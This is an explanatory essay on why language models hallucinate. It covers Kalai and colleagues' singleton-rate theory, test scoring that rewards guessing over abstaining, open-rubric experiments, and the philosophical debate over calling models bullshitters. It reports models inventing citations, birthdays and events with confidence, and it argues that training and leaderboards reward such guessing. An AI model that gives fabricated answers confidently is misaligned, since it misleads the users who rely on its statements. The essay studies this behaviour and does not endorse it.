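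So far the theory supports Andrej Karpathy's separation of the model from the assistant, since good prediction produces errors wherever the right answer can't be learned. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of objectives and incentives that people chose, "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". The theorem applies only to base models, because post-training can break the calibration that the proof relies on, so it doesn't settle whether an assistant has to make such errors.

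### Facts that appear only once

The best-known result estimates how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. It treats each person's birthday as a random date unrelated to anyone else's. Let U be the chance that a birthday fact drawn from the same source as the training text is about someone whose birthday is not in the training text.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, since the training text holds no information about them. By then the judge's verdict on every possible date is fixed. However it has divided up the dates, it will on average be wrong half the time about these people. So err_iiv is at least about U/2, and by the theorem err is at least about U.

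Nobody can observe U directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it. If we remove one statement at random from a collection of N, the rest doesn't contain it exactly when it occurred only once. The chance of this is S/N, the share of statements that occur once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate.

If a training text contains 1,000 birthday facts and 200 of them occur only once, the singleton rate is 20%, and a base model should make errors on at least about 20% of such facts. The model may get all 200 of those birthdays right, because it can memorise a fact it has seen once. The errors fall on people who are missing from the text, and the singleton rate only estimates how much is missing.

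The exact statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ S/N − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for an unlucky sample, and it is large. When N is 1,000 it comes to about 2.4, so the guarantee is empty and the 20% is only an estimate. With 100 million facts the term shrinks to about 0.015. A singleton rate of 20% then guarantees an error rate of about 18%, if δ is zero.

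Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), had proved an earlier version that left out questions and abstentions. Including abstentions matters because it shows that plenty of "I don't know" in the training text would not cure the problem. A calibrated model learns to write "I don't know" as often as the training text does, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program that memorises every fact it has seen and picks at random for the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for this setting.

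The result explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since the date appears many times in the training text. It also fits their good spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn. It doesn't explain every error. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters, which makes counting awkward even though no fact was missing from its training text. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

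### Why the guesses survive post-training

Developers want post-training to remove confident falsehoods, and it removes many. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to how developers measure progress. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student taking an exam marked this way, scores higher on average by guessing than by leaving a blank.

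If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, and a correct answer earns 1 point with no penalty for errors, answering earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering still scores better on average when the chance is 4% or 1 in 365, because the average stays above 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 points, so abstaining is better.

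An answer with probability c of being right scores c − (1 − c)L on average, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This is positive exactly when c is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score, 40% answer | Average score, 80% answer | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
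| 9 | 0.9 | −5.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

(The first preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that feature on influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so a fabrication may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models used as judges often mark fluent but false answers as correct.

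Marking answers only as right or wrong hides information, as tests of two OpenAI models from 2025 show. Researchers gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. GPT-5-mini was less accurate in the first test because it declined to guess, not because it was less able to answer.

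Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so replacing guesses with abstentions makes a model look worse. Human raters who prefer confident answers may also encourage guessing. This argument rests on incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training otherwise identical models under different marking schemes to see which fabricated more. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* also acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument is still persuasive, because it would be surprising if years of selecting for high scores had no effect on guessing, which raises them.

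### Stating the marking scheme in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves the marking scheme unstated. The size of the penalty matters because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong expansion of "PGGB" is a nuisance, while a wrong figure for the number of people an elevator can carry could be dangerous. With an open rubric, test writers also don't have to agree on one right penalty, since a good model should be able to adapt to any.

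Some of the prompts express the scheme as a reward for abstaining. Abstaining earns t points, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. This gives the same threshold as the penalty. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering has a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to see whether each marking scheme would reward a developer for adding a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The program returns the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. An invented date often changes from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's birthday did, so the safeguard catches many fabrications, though it also discards some right answers.

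Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
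| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy, and the safeguard lowers it for all four models, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave the safeguard out. Under open rubrics, the safeguard raises every model's score with or without a penalty, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

Two details make the result less striking. The safeguard already helps under a closed rubric once errors carry a penalty, so much of the benefit comes from the penalty and not from stating it. The researchers also changed the safeguard in the open test without a penalty. Because the instructions forbade abstaining, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. That change was sensible, and only an open rubric makes it possible, but it means the third column doesn't show the original safeguard becoming harmless.

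Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Doubts about the theory

Kalai and colleagues answer most complaints about their simplified assumptions by saying that more realistic ones would add errors. This is fair for two of the assumptions, since real training text contains mistakes and real facts can be worded in many ways, and both should add errors. It doesn't work for the assumption that facts are random, because many rare facts come with clues. A surname is a clue to where a person was born, and a book's title is often a clue to its subject. A model that uses such clues will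 make fewer errors than the singleton rate predicts. Birthdays suit the theory unusually well because almost nothing predicts them.

The main theorem is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions. Its lower bound on the error rate subtracts |V|/|E| from twice err_iiv. For these questions |V|/|E| equals 1, and err_iiv can hardly exceed one half, so nothing is left after the subtraction. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions that avoids this problem.

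Invented references, perhaps the most notorious fabrications, are harder to explain this way. Researchers list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Invented references would then be errors of a poor model, like mistakes in letter-counting. That may well be right, but the explanation is much looser than the one for birthdays and gives no predicted rate. Kalai and colleagues do cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

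There is also disagreement over what hallucinations are, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025). The preprint's mathematics works for any defined set of errors, but it counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wholly invented. The theory still fits fabrication well. If the training text is entirely true, it can't support a false statement, so every error in the theory is also unsupported. The bound misses only unsupported guesses that happen to be right, which for birthdays are about one in 365.

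### Doubts about the cure

Xing's main objection is commercial. Xing argues that users would soon leave ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions. The 30% is Xing's own estimate, and the theory gives no such figure for the questions people put to assistants. To support the argument, Xing describes an air-quality project in Salt Lake City whose displays drew less engagement when they flagged uncertain readings. This is weak evidence, although Mikhail Parakhin's complaint that a cautious Bing became "super-boring" also supports Xing's view. But an assistant can avoid a confident guess without refusing to answer, for example by saying "I would guess 1987, but I'm not sure". Kalai and colleagues would like tests to give credit for such hedged answers too.

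Xing also argues that models that estimate their own uncertainty cost too much to run for consumer products. This is true of the safeguard in the experiment, which needs two answers and a comparison for each question. But the main proposal is to change the marking, and a model that had learned when to abstain could do so in a single pass. OpenAI adds in its post that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

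Evidence is mixed on whether models follow the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion adjustable numbers each. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

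Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions moved by at most 3.4 points. In another test, Moon gave each model the probability that its answer was correct, so it only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. These models apparently respond to the mention of abstaining and not to the stakes. More "I don't know" answers are therefore poor evidence that a model is using its probability of being correct to decide whether to answer, although all of Moon's models were far less capable than frontier models.

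Training can change this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues to the way the training method rescales scores. The method collects several answers to the same question, scores them, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the training signals are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1. The division erases the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one, so the model has almost no way to learn it.

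He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties during training to keep them from outweighing everything else. They then trained a small Qwen model. As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by the older methods hardly changed. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its 81% accuracy was still well short of the 90% requested.

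Kalai and colleagues concede that most users never state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under open rubrics could still guess in ordinary conversation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated the default threshold that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applies when the prompt doesn't give one, by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with how often it abstained. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. A default like that may be reasonable for trivia, but a lawyer looking for precedents needs a much higher one, which the assistant would have to infer from the request.

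## The case that language models are bullshitters

Kalai and colleagues treat an invented birthday as a wrong answer that better grading could discourage. People who call language models bullshitters object to the right answers too, because they hold that nothing in the way a model writes is aimed at truth. On their view, a model that got every birthday right might still be bullshitting.

### How the charge began

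OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In December, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in NPR's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you* that using it was like chatting with "an omniscient, eager-to-please intern who sometimes lies to you". The data scientist Teresa Kubacka told NPR that she had tested ChatGPT by asking about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", which she had made up. The explanation was so specific that she checked whether the thing existed. It cited well-known physicists, but the publications it attributed to them did not exist.

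Inventions like this did not deter Mollick. In *The Mechanical Professor*, published in One Useful Thing, he describes asking ChatGPT for a chapter. He would not vouch for the chapter's accuracy, but he thought it could serve as a basis for writing.

An intern who would rather make something up than disappoint the boss is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to a liar, who has to think he knows the truth. "Lies" is therefore not quite the right word for the electromagnon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the comparison with bullshit in the same month, in AI as Normal Technology's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, because developers train the models to produce "plausible text, not true statements". They too expected ChatGPT to be extremely useful for some tasks. By early January, the charge had reached the philosophers and social scientists who read Crooked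 Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023).

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu made the case more fully that April, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). If ChatGPT puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion, they argue, it is working as designed, because its makers built it to guess when its training text doesn't supply an answer. They acknowledge that bullshitting seems to require someone with an aim, but answer that this can be the developer. On their account, a program bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care to make its output as true and consistent as possible.

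This version needs no claims about what goes on inside the program. But it makes the charge depend on how developers behave, so a company that worked hard enough on accuracy could clear itself.

### Soft and hard bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, turned the charge into a detailed argument in 2024, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They begin by dividing up Frankfurt's concept:

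- *Bullshit* in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- *Hard bullshit* is bullshit that the speaker produces with the intention of misleading the audience about what he is up to.
- *Soft bullshit* is bullshit that the speaker produces without that intention.

Hard bullshit is Frankfurt's official account, which includes the pretence he called indispensable. Hicks and colleagues also recognise a softer kind because some of Frankfurt's own examples don't fit the hard kind. These include Fania Pascal's remark about the dog, and advertising. Marlboro's advertisements suggested that smokers were as brave as cowboys, but the public expects such claims from advertisers, so it is odd to accuse them of hiding what they are doing.

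They also argue from the harm that bullshit does. Frankfurt feared that a casual attitude to truth would damage the institutions that depend on telling true from false. Someone who talks for the sake of talking adds to that damage whether or not he is hiding anything.

### The argument by cases

Hicks and colleagues then argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whatever one thinks about machine minds:

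1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, for the trivial reason that it doesn't intend anything.
3. If it has some, they follow its design. Its makers designed it to produce text that readers can't tell from human writing, so it aims to be convincing and not to be accurate.
4. Either way, it doesn't intend to convey truths. It is therefore indifferent to the truth of its output, and that output is bullshit.

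("At least soft" is a loose way to put this, because the definitions make soft and hard bullshit exclude each other. What they mean is that the output is bullshit in the general sense, and soft unless someone also intends to mislead.)

Hicks and colleagues offer an explanation for why ChatGPT is often right. If people write true things more often than chance would produce them, true sentences will tend to be more likely continuations than false ones, so a program that predicts text will produce many true statements. Human bullshitters also say many true things, because it makes them more convincing. ChatGPT can therefore be right more often than chance without caring about the truth.

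Step 2 seems to imply that rocks bullshit, since they have no intentions either. Hicks and colleagues agree that not caring about the truth isn't enough to make something a bullshitter. A rock produces no text, and a book contains text that somebody else wrote. ChatGPT produces its own sentences, which most people accept are meaningful, and it at least appears to make statements independently of its users and designers. Its design also makes it a good tool for bullshitting, in a way that pens and dictionaries are not.

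That excludes rocks but not a talking clock, which has no intentions, produces meaningful sentences, and seems to tell people the time. Nobody would call the clock a bullshitter, and the natural reason is that its makers built it to be right. Step 2 therefore depends on the claim about design in step 3, and the argument relies more on facts about how developers build models than its either-or form suggests.

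Hicks and colleagues say fairly little about those facts and describe training mostly as predicting the next word. In their popular version, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that human trainers later judge whether the output is sensible speech. They don't discuss whether those trainers reward accuracy.

### Who intends to mislead?

For hard bullshit there must be an intention to mislead, and Hicks and colleagues suggest three places to look for it.

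One possible bullshitter is the user. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT doesn't care whether it is true and wants the teacher to believe that an attentive person wrote it. On this view, the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". This requires only that the user have the wrong intentions. Hicks and colleagues find the description incomplete because ChatGPT makes up the essay itself, whereas a thesaurus only supplies impressive words that a student can use to pad one. They place ChatGPT somewhere between a tool like a thesaurus and a person who bullshits on his own initiative.

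Many users care about truth, however. Kubacka did, and so does a lawyer who asks an assistant for precedents. In their cases, the intention would have to be the developer's, as Bergstrom and Ogbunu proposed, or the program's own.

Hicks and colleagues look for the program's own intention in its function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that pumped, and some philosophers explain the aims of people and animals in a similar way. Training resembles artificial selection, so perhaps it gives ChatGPT a function that amounts to an intention. On their view this function is to come across as a normal partner in conversation, with beliefs and purposes, which is misleading if it has none. The argument needs three premises:

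- selection can give a program something that counts as an intention;
- training selected for seeming human, and not for informing people;
- seeming human amounts to deceiving people about what the program is up to.

The premise about what training selected for is empirical, and it fits a base model better than an assistant that developers chose partly for its scores on factual tests. The premise about deception is doubtful for a product that comes with a warning. OpenAI was already telling users in December 2022, as NPR noted, that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information".

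The remaining argument uses what the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational and asking what it believes and wants. This works well for chess programs, because an opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can often predict its next move without knowing its code. Hicks and colleagues argue that treating ChatGPT as wanting to convey truth leads to bad predictions, and that it is better to treat it as trying to pass for a person.

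This requires that an intention can be real enough to matter just because it is useful for prediction, which many philosophers would deny. It also requires that "trying to pass for a person" gives the best predictions, which is not obvious. An ordinary person asked for a stranger's birthday says "I don't know", but the model in Kalai's example gave three different dates. "Trying to seem knowledgeable" fits that model better. Neither description fits GPT-5-mini very well, since it declined to answer more than half of the questions in SimpleQA.

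Hicks and colleagues admit that the charge of hard bullshit depends on controversial views about minds, and they are much more confident about the charge of soft bullshit. In a short recording, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries doubts that the models are approaching general intelligence. But he says that if they are, it is "in some ways worse" for them, because then they really do intend to deceive us.

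### Why true answers count

On Frankfurt's account, a true statement can still be bullshit. Hicks and colleagues apply the word to everything ChatGPT writes. The same process produces its true and false sentences, and in their Scientific American article they stress that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things".

In the Fast Company article *Why experts are using the word 'bullshit' to describe AI's flaws*, Sullivan explains the idea with the example of a used-car salesman. The salesman has talking points that he thinks will sell the car, and he would use the same ones whether or not they were true.

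A language model is only partly like a salesman who praises a car's smooth gearbox even when the gearbox has failed. If France moved its capital to Lyon, people would write about it, and a model trained on the new text would answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital. The model's answers therefore depend on the facts, through the people who wrote the training text. Hicks and colleagues can accept this, since they say ChatGPT tracks truth only indirectly and incidentally. The disagreement is then about whether an indirect connection is good enough, and for the capital of France most users would say it is.

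They advise being wary of relying on any of the output. That is sensible when a reader can't tell good answers from bad. But "bullshit", used this broadly, has the same drawback as Karpathy's "hallucination", because it covers both real and invented references.

### The case for changing the word

Hicks and colleagues think that "hallucination" is a bad metaphor with bad effects. In their Scientific American article, they contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger. Macbeth is using his eyes normally, and they are nearly always reliable, but this time something has gone wrong. ChatGPT has no eyes, and it produces falsehoods in the same way it produces everything else.

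The technology journalist Benj Edwards prefers "confabulation", which, unlike "hallucination", doesn't imply perception. Hicks and colleagues object that it still suggests an exceptional gap in an otherwise working memory, and a speaker who is trying to report what he remembers. Bergstrom and Ogbunu also consider it better than "hallucination", but they reject both medical terms because they imply a malfunction.

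The Scientific American article gives three reasons why the choice of word matters. A misleading word gives the public a wrong idea of how the technology works. A word from human psychology encourages people to see a mind in the program, as they did with ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. And if people think of the program as an agent that made a mistake, they may not blame the companies and users who are responsible. In an email to Sullivan, Hicks said that the new word would help consumers and regulators understand why models "often get things wrong".

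These worries about how words affect people are reasonable, but Hicks and colleagues offer no experiment to support them. "Bullshitter" also usually refers to a person. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects all three words as metaphors drawn from the human mind. This objection applies less to "bullshit machine" than to "bullshitter", though Hicks and colleagues use both.

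They also argue that the wrong word leads people to the wrong repairs. If a model is hallucinating its sources, the obvious cure is to connect it to real ones, but they say attempts to do this had failed. Their evidence concerns systems from 2023. In one test that year, GPT-4 with access to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha did moderately better on simple problems. It still made mistakes, especially on problems with several steps, and it often failed to put a question in a form Wolfram Alpha could accept. Models with search engines also still gave fake information fairly often.

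That verdict soon became outdated, as the repair that the word "hallucination" suggests turned out not to be such a bad one. Sullivan, reporting on their argument, already notes that giving models access to reliable documents had reduced hallucinations in many contexts, though they persisted in products such as the search tool Perplexity. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI announced "significant advances" in reducing hallucinations with GPT-5.

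Their explanation of how tools can fail has held up better. A model writes a search query the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely text, so it can search for the wrong thing or misreport the results. Slater and Humphries used the term "bullshit" again in a two-page 2025 article, *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"*.

### Training for approval

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) traces the problem to post-training, which Hicks and colleagues say little about. DeVilling argues that RLHF raters like helpful, complete and polished answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound as if it knows. One example is a chatbot that has no access to shipping records but tells a customer that a parcel should arrive in three to five business days.

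DeVilling calls the result *structural indifference*. On this account, an assertion is bullshit when its force depends on the impression it makes and not on the evidence for it. No one has to decide whether the program has intentions, because the indifference lies in the reward. DeVilling describes this as "bullshit without bullshitter". (The title is therefore misleading, since a polite liar of this kind doesn't lie.)

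The mechanism is plausible, but DeVilling overstates it in writing that in this system "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes the model towards truth. Suppose that a model's guess has a chance c of being right, that raters catch a wrong answer with probability d, and that they approve of every answer except the ones they catch. The chance of approval is then

1 − (1 − c)d

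If a guess has a 20% chance of being right and raters catch a quarter of wrong answers, they approve of the guess 80% of the time. If they approve of "I don't know" only 30% of the time, training will favour guessing, as DeVilling says. But a guess with a 60% chance of being right wins approval 90% of the time, so training still rewards accuracy a little. That reward disappears only when d, the share of wrong answers raters catch, is zero. If raters caught every error, the 20% guess would win approval only 20% of the time, and "I don't know" would do better. The degree of this kind of indifference therefore depends on how well the raters check.

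*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and its examples don't isolate RLHF as the cause. In one, a commercial model gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM and apologises when the user points out that it has no clock. A base model could easily have produced the same time, since pretraining alone leads to invented details. In another, a coding assistant writes code for a library that doesn't exist, but the user had called the library "hypothetical". The assistant's added claim that this library was faster than the standard one is a better example. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to those of physicians, but nobody in that study separately assessed accuracy, so it can't show that the evaluators preferred style to accuracy.

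OpenAI's charts, which show that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before, fit the theory better. But DeVilling argues that even perfect calibration would not be enough. A model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated. If every answer reads "The answer is X", though, a reader can't tell that each has a 30% chance of being wrong and will be misled 15 times.

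DeVilling therefore proposes to compare how confident an answer sounds with how much evidence supports it:

Φ = expressed confidence / support from evidence

A value near 1 means the two match, and a much higher value means the answer sounds surer than it should. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody can compute Φ yet, because there is no agreed measure of support. The practical proposal is simpler and close to that of Kalai and colleagues. Raters would reward "I don't know" when the model has little to go on and penalise confident speculation.

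This remedy distinguishes DeVilling's view from that of the Glasgow philosophers. If the indifference comes from what raters reward, developers can reduce it by changing the reward. But if a model is a bullshitter because it cannot care about anything, as Hicks and colleagues also maintain, changing its training would help only if that gave the model the capacity to care.

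## The case against calling language models bullshitters

Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that a language model bullshits because it produces sentences without caring whether they are true. Some critics think this assumes too much of the model, because a program that can't care about anything isn't a speaker at all, let alone a careless one. Others think the model deserves more credit, because its answers follow the facts well enough to be useful. The critics also disagree about whether to keep the word "bullshit" for certain outputs or drop it altogether.

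### Can a program say anything?

Hicks and colleagues count a speaker as indifferent to truth if it has no attitude towards the truth. In a 2024 reply in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher notes that one could instead require a positive attitude of not caring, but she doesn't press the point. She objects that there may be no speaker. On the standard view, saying something requires the right kind of intentions. Stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but nobody is offering a greeting. If a model has no intentions either, it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

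Fisher accepts that ChatGPT's sentences are not accidental. Developers designed it to answer questions, and "The capital of France is Paris" conveys information to the person who asked. But a machine can convey information without being a speaker. When a station's software announces that the 9:40 is cancelled, the railway company is using it to tell passengers. When a model gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 15 June, no one at the company that trained it is telling the user that date.

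Hicks and colleagues half concede the point in their Scientific American article, where they write that the idea of ChatGPT conversing with us "might be a bit of a pretense". Their best answer is to keep the pretence and admit to it. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a post on Springer Nature's site for researchers, does this. It denies that the model holds attitudes and says only that its behaviour causes the same practical problem as a bullshitter's, because the usual cues to truthfulness stop working. This is a reasonable position, but it turns "ChatGPT is bullshit" into a comparison. Fisher's objection therefore succeeds against the literal claim but does little to weaken the warning about the practical problem.

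### Bullshitting without a mind

Fisher thinks the likeness to human bullshitters is real, so she rewrites the definition to do without a speaker. A system engages in what she calls *mindless bullshitting* when

- it issues propositional content, meaning something that can be true or false;
- it does so in reply to a fact-seeking prompt;
- it has not assessed that content for truth or falsity.

The condition about prompts makes the charge depend on what the user wants. If Kalai asks a model for his birthday and it outputs "15 June" unchecked, that is mindless bullshitting, but the same output is not if a novelist asked for a character's birthday. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) makes a similar exception for a chatbot's "sorry". People don't expect apologies to track truth as assertions do, so it makes no sense to condemn an apology for indifference to truth. The paper adds that one could follow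 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and extend the concept to other kinds of speech. An apology made without regard to who did wrong would then count as bullshit, but in a broader sense than Frankfurt's.

Many prompts are harder to classify. A user who asks for a cover letter isn't asking a factual question, but an invented degree in the letter could lose them the job. A historical novelist may want the model to invent a dinner but give the real date of a battle. Fisher's condition probably has to apply to each claim in an answer rather than to the whole prompt.

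Because of the condition about assessment, the charge depends on checking. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT, "Could you describe the time when John Major fell in a pond?" It replied that Major, then the British prime minister, had fallen in during the summer of 1992 while chatting to guests at a garden party or something similar. It said he had stepped too close to the edge and had come out soaked and smiling in front of the photographers. In November she asked exactly the same question, and ChatGPT replied that there was no widely known or documented incident of the kind and that she might be misremembering.

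ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, though she doesn't insist on that explanation. Two replies are too few to confirm it. OpenAI may have trained the model to treat odd questions more cautiously, or an unchanged program could have produced both replies, since the picking step is random. The cause matters under her definition because if ChatGPT wrote the November reply in the usual way, with no check, that reply was mindless bullshitting too, although it was right and useful.

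Fisher holds that a system stops bullshitting if it checks a draft against published sources before showing it to the user, or looks up the answer before writing anything. The result needn't be true, nor the sources good, just as a person who trusts a bad newspaper is mistaken but isn't a bullshitter. So an assistant that copies a false date from an unreliable website isn't bullshitting, while a model that answers "Paris" from its training alone is. Frankfurt might have accepted this, since he located the fault in how people make bullshit rather than in the qualities of the result. But people also answer "Paris" without looking it up, and Fisher doesn't call them bullshitters, because they are voicing a belief. Her definition treats models fairly only if nothing in ordinary next-token prediction plays the role that belief plays in people. She writes that, as far as we know, nothing does,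 but experiments could overturn that claim.

Hicks and colleagues could accept most of this, since the definition still covers a bare language model answering factual questions. They could add that a search tool doesn't make a model care about truth, but Fisher's definition doesn't require it to care. They would still have to give up the claim that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit, which is a large concession now that many assistants can search.

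### Bullshit without a motive

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, does not object to calling bullshit on AI in the right circumstances, and offers a short guide to doing so. But Tigard thinks recent accounts have been too quick to conclude that the models themselves are bullshitting, since models lack the aims of Frankfurt's bullshitter. His Fourth of July orator wants to look patriotic, but a model that outputs "15 June" has nothing to gain from the answer.

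In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a column for Times Higher Education, Routledge (2025) treats motive as essential to bullshit. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's project was moral, and that the bullshitter endangers respect for truth by pursuing some other goal without regard to it. Without such a goal, the concept "collapses and loses its moral bite". Someone singing a song or rehearsing a play is also indifferent to whether the words are true, but is hardly bullshitting.

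The singer example is fairly easy to answer. Frankfurt, in a passage quoted in The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), ties bullshit to activities for which the difference between truth and falsehood is "crucial". Telling someone a birthday is such an activity, unlike singing. Hicks and colleagues can therefore exclude singers without mentioning motives, but only if they limit the charge to factual requests, much as Fisher does.

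Frankfurt's example of Fania Pascal is also a problem for Routledge. She felt dreadful and said so, with no apparent ulterior motive. If her remark about the dog was bullshit, bullshit doesn't require such a motive. Routledge could reply that her remark is a poor example of bullshit, and many readers would agree.

Another reply, from Bergstrom and Ogbunu in Undark, is that the motive belongs to the company. The Bachelor raises the objection that the makers surely care about truth, since unreliable models wouldn't support such an enormous industry. Hicks and colleagues could say that a company that wants accuracy because it sells is like Carson's exam student, who checks her facts only to keep her marks. But publishers of atlases and railway timetables also have commercial reasons for accuracy, and nobody calls their products bullshit for that reason.

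DeVilling's reply, which replaces the motive with the reward, is more promising. It doesn't require the program to have aims or the company to be cynical, but it makes the charge of bullshitting a matter of degree.

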